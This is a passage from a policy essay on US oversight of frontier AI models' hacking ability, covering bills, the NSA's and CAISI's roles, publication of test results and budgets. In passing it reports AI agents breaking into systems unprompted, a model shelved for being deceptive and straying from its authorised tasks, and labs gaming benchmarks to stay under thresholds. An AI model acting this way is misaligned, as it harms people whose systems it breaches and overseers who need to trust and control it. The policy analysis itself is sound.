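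But the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and in many of the incidents nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. Liability of any kind, however, deals with a break-in after it has happened, and it works best against a company that can be found and can pay. A criminal using a released model may be untraceable and unable to pay, so there is still a case for testing before release even if Chilson is right about the labs' own accidents.

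*Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, compares AI models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the United States vets before they reach the public. Medicines are the closest match to what he wants. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which is closer to what AI developers do now, although no one has written equivalent standards for AI.

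### What Congress has proposed

Members of both parties and developers have made proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earlier urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. OpenAI has gone further and proposed compulsory evaluation by CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release under this plan.

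In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Another July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have outside assessors judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It is hard to see how assessors could judge this from a hacking test, which measures neither the benefits nor how well the victims defend themselves.

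In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators included Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, so the bill may not cover hacking.

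The main proposal since the November elections is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, whose sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies for violations, and give the government a narrow emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions outside checks on companies' work but doesn't specify who would test a model for hacking ability, or when.

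| Proposal | What it would require | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | Evaluation by CAISI before release | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Ability to slow or shut down a model | Homeland Security, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Outside assessment, at least when catastrophic risk is imminent | Government, by emergency order |
| Senate draft, September | Design aimed at preventing catastrophe | Government, subject to the courts |
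| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Government, in an emergency |

Only OpenAI's plan clearly centres on a government test before release. The most striking power in the other four plans is the power to stop a model. An official who used it without a test would have to rely on the developer's word or on a report like Amazon's.

None of these is close to becoming law. Seven of the 26 founding members of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). That is more Republican interest than one might expect given the White House's position, but far short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a presidential veto.

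### Other powers behind a voluntary review

The order sets no penalty for declining the review, but the government can still use export controls, as it did against Fable 5, or ask for a delay, as it did with GPT-5.6. It also has powers it hasn't yet used this way. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggested two ways to use them, neither of which would need a new law. The government could give federal contracts only to labs whose models it had evaluated and approved, and it could use the Defense Production Act to make labs report on hacking risks.

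A review tied to federal contracts would in practice be compulsory for a company that sells to the Pentagon, but it would remain optional for one with no federal customers.

In their August letter, the senators asked which legal powers officials rely on when they informally tell a company to change a model and hint at export controls if it refuses. Few people would call a company's consent under that pressure voluntary. A statute would at least force officials to put such demands in writing and defend them in court.

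If review is compulsory, a company may hand over only what the law requires, a drawback that supporters of compulsion tend to overlook. In 2025 OpenAI's engineers met British testers about once a week and showed them the written reasoning of the company's safety monitors, which a statute would be unlikely to specify. The law could still set a minimum, such as 30 days with a reduced-safeguard version, and developers could continue to offer more.

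### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

People who think a law is unnecessary can point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved after its own tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

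So a developer will sometimes stop a model when no law requires it to, even when the model is nearly ready to sell. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April is a second example. Both are evidence that restraint is possible despite competition.

They are much weaker evidence that restraint will continue when it is needed. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the test and judged the result, and it could change any of these next year. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face breach and three months after the government limited GPT-5.6, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do without government scrutiny.

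The reason for the failure matters too. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so in this case the company's commercial interests matched the safety concerns. But a model that is superb at hacking can be an excellent product, because the same skill makes it good at programming. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards, despite its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. That may have been the right decision, but supporters of compulsory review don't want a company to make such decisions alone.

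### Who gets to see the results?

According to press reports in June 2026, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If he did, the instruction either lapsed or had exceptions, because CAISI published results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and for GLM-5.3 in September.

All three models are Chinese, and American models appear in this work only for comparison. CAISI published findings on new American models in 2024 but does not seem to have done so since June 2026. Its recent work could therefore teach a reader a lot about which Chinese models to worry about, but very little about whether the latest American model was ready for release.

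Officials have good reasons to keep some details of the tests secret. Publishing a task can make it less useful as a test, and replacing a cyber range like Zero Energy takes months. The NSA's tests may also use vulnerabilities that aren't public. If developers knew the exact benchmark, they could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned Axios that labs might "game" benchmarks to get around regulation.

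Attackers could also use a detailed report. If it described how a model got past a particular defence, they could copy the method. They would learn less from a score alone, mainly which model to try, and they could probably work that out from the developer's advertising.

One argument for openness is that outsiders can catch testers' mistakes. Researchers traced GPT-5.4's implausibly low score on a security quiz to a single setting because they could inspect the software. If a classified test had a subtler fault, a dangerous model might pass and nobody outside the agency could object. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Officials could apply a threshold strictly to a company they disliked and loosely to a friendly one, and neither company could prove it.

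The campaigners who asked the White House to publish its framework called in their letter for "the parameters of the process", as quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That is a smaller request than this debate might suggest, because the government could meet it without revealing any test question.

### Publishing the method and a summary

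Britain's AISI already publishes some parts of its evaluations and withholds others. In its report on Zero Energy, it gave the results, costs and conditions of the runs and admitted a mistake in the router's settings, but it did not release the network for download.

In an American version, the government could publish a one- or two-page summary on the day Alder releases Juniper, the invented model from earlier. The summary would state which checkpoint the government tested, for how many days, with which safeguards and with what computing budget. It would also give the number of attempts and successes for each kind of test. The tasks, the exploits and the model's logs would stay secret. Once a task was too easy to be useful, the government could publish it in full so that outsiders could check how good the old tests had been.

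The threshold is harder to handle. The government could describe it in words, for example as the ability to take over a well-defended company network without help in most attempts. It could keep the test network and the exact success rate secret. Alder would then have some idea of whether Juniper was likely to be covered.

To show that they hadn't moved the threshold after seeing a model, officials could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the rule on the day they adopted it, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws. A judge or inspector with clearance could later check the rule against the fingerprint. (Officials would have to add some random text first, or anyone could guess percentages until one matched.)

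Publishing results would still do some harm. A bad score on launch day would hurt the developer, and a company that takes part voluntarily might respond by leaving. This is the main reason public reporting depends on compulsory review, since a tester that needs a company's permission to examine its next model has a reason to soften its report on the last one.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

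The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and judges models by it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The officials the director must consult all work for the government too.

The practical argument for this arrangement is that the NSA has hacking expertise. If the agency handed its tests to a separate judge, more people would know its secrets, and the judge might not understand the results.

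But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, which gives it an interest in the outcome that a testing laboratory wouldn't have. Suppose Juniper finds an unknown flaw in a common router during the test. The NSA's defenders would want the manufacturer to fix it. Its attackers might want to keep it for use against a foreign ministry. The NSA could also benefit from a delay to Juniper's release, because it would have the model to itself for longer. There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on such motives in a review, but secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

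The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would appoint some of them as assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work in a similar way when it approves cloud computing services.

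These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. That is an advantage over private testers. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that METR investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI decides which outsiders may see its unreleased models, and nondisclosure agreements limit what those outsiders can say, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

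The centres would be less independent of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and the Federation itself lists their existing work with the agencies as a strength. A centre that embarrassed its main customer might worry about its next contract. Its review would still be more likely to catch an honest mistake than no review, particularly if two centres scored the same logs separately. It would be a weaker check on deliberate abuse, which a court or a congressional committee with access to the results would be better placed to catch.

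The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. NIST could do this without any change to the tests.

Private assessors could do the reviews instead, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market doesn't exist yet, so the government has to start the work and could gradually hand it over to firms it has approved. That order seems sensible, because if developers chose and paid their own assessors, the assessors would have much the same reason to be lenient as a voluntary tester has.

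### How much testing can each agency do?

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too small to assess models systematically. Before its move to the Cabinet Office, AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, more than five times CAISI's budget at recent exchange rates. The NSA does not publish the size or cost of its model-testing team. It may well have the most skilled testers of the three, but Congress and the public can't judge from published figures whether it has enough.

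The British and American budgets both pay for much more than hacking tests, so the comparison is rough. At about two evaluations a month, CAISI could spend at most $625,000 on each from its $15 million budget, and only if it did nothing else. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that budget would cover 60 people, with nothing left for computers.

Running the tests costs relatively little, as the Zero Energy results showed. The larger costs are hiring specialists who can read failed attempts and improve the tools, and building new ranges as models solve the old ones. AI companies want to hire the same specialists and offer salaries that governments can't match.

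In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to ensure that CAISSI, as the centre is now called, has the money and expertise to keep up. They also wanted the Energy Department and its national laboratories to test models, supplemented by qualified outside testers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They asked for security standards for developers' own test environments, which a review of the finished model would miss. In August, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had raised similar questions about federal oversight of unreleased models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

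A compulsory review could hardly work without more testers, who would also help a voluntary one. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would then cover only the models CAISI could review in time. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each review takes that long, and CAISI can run two at a time. If developers submit five models on 1 September, two are reviewed and three can be released without a review. If the law instead made every developer wait for a completed review, the fifth model could be released at the end of November. Twice as many testers would bring that forward to the end of October.
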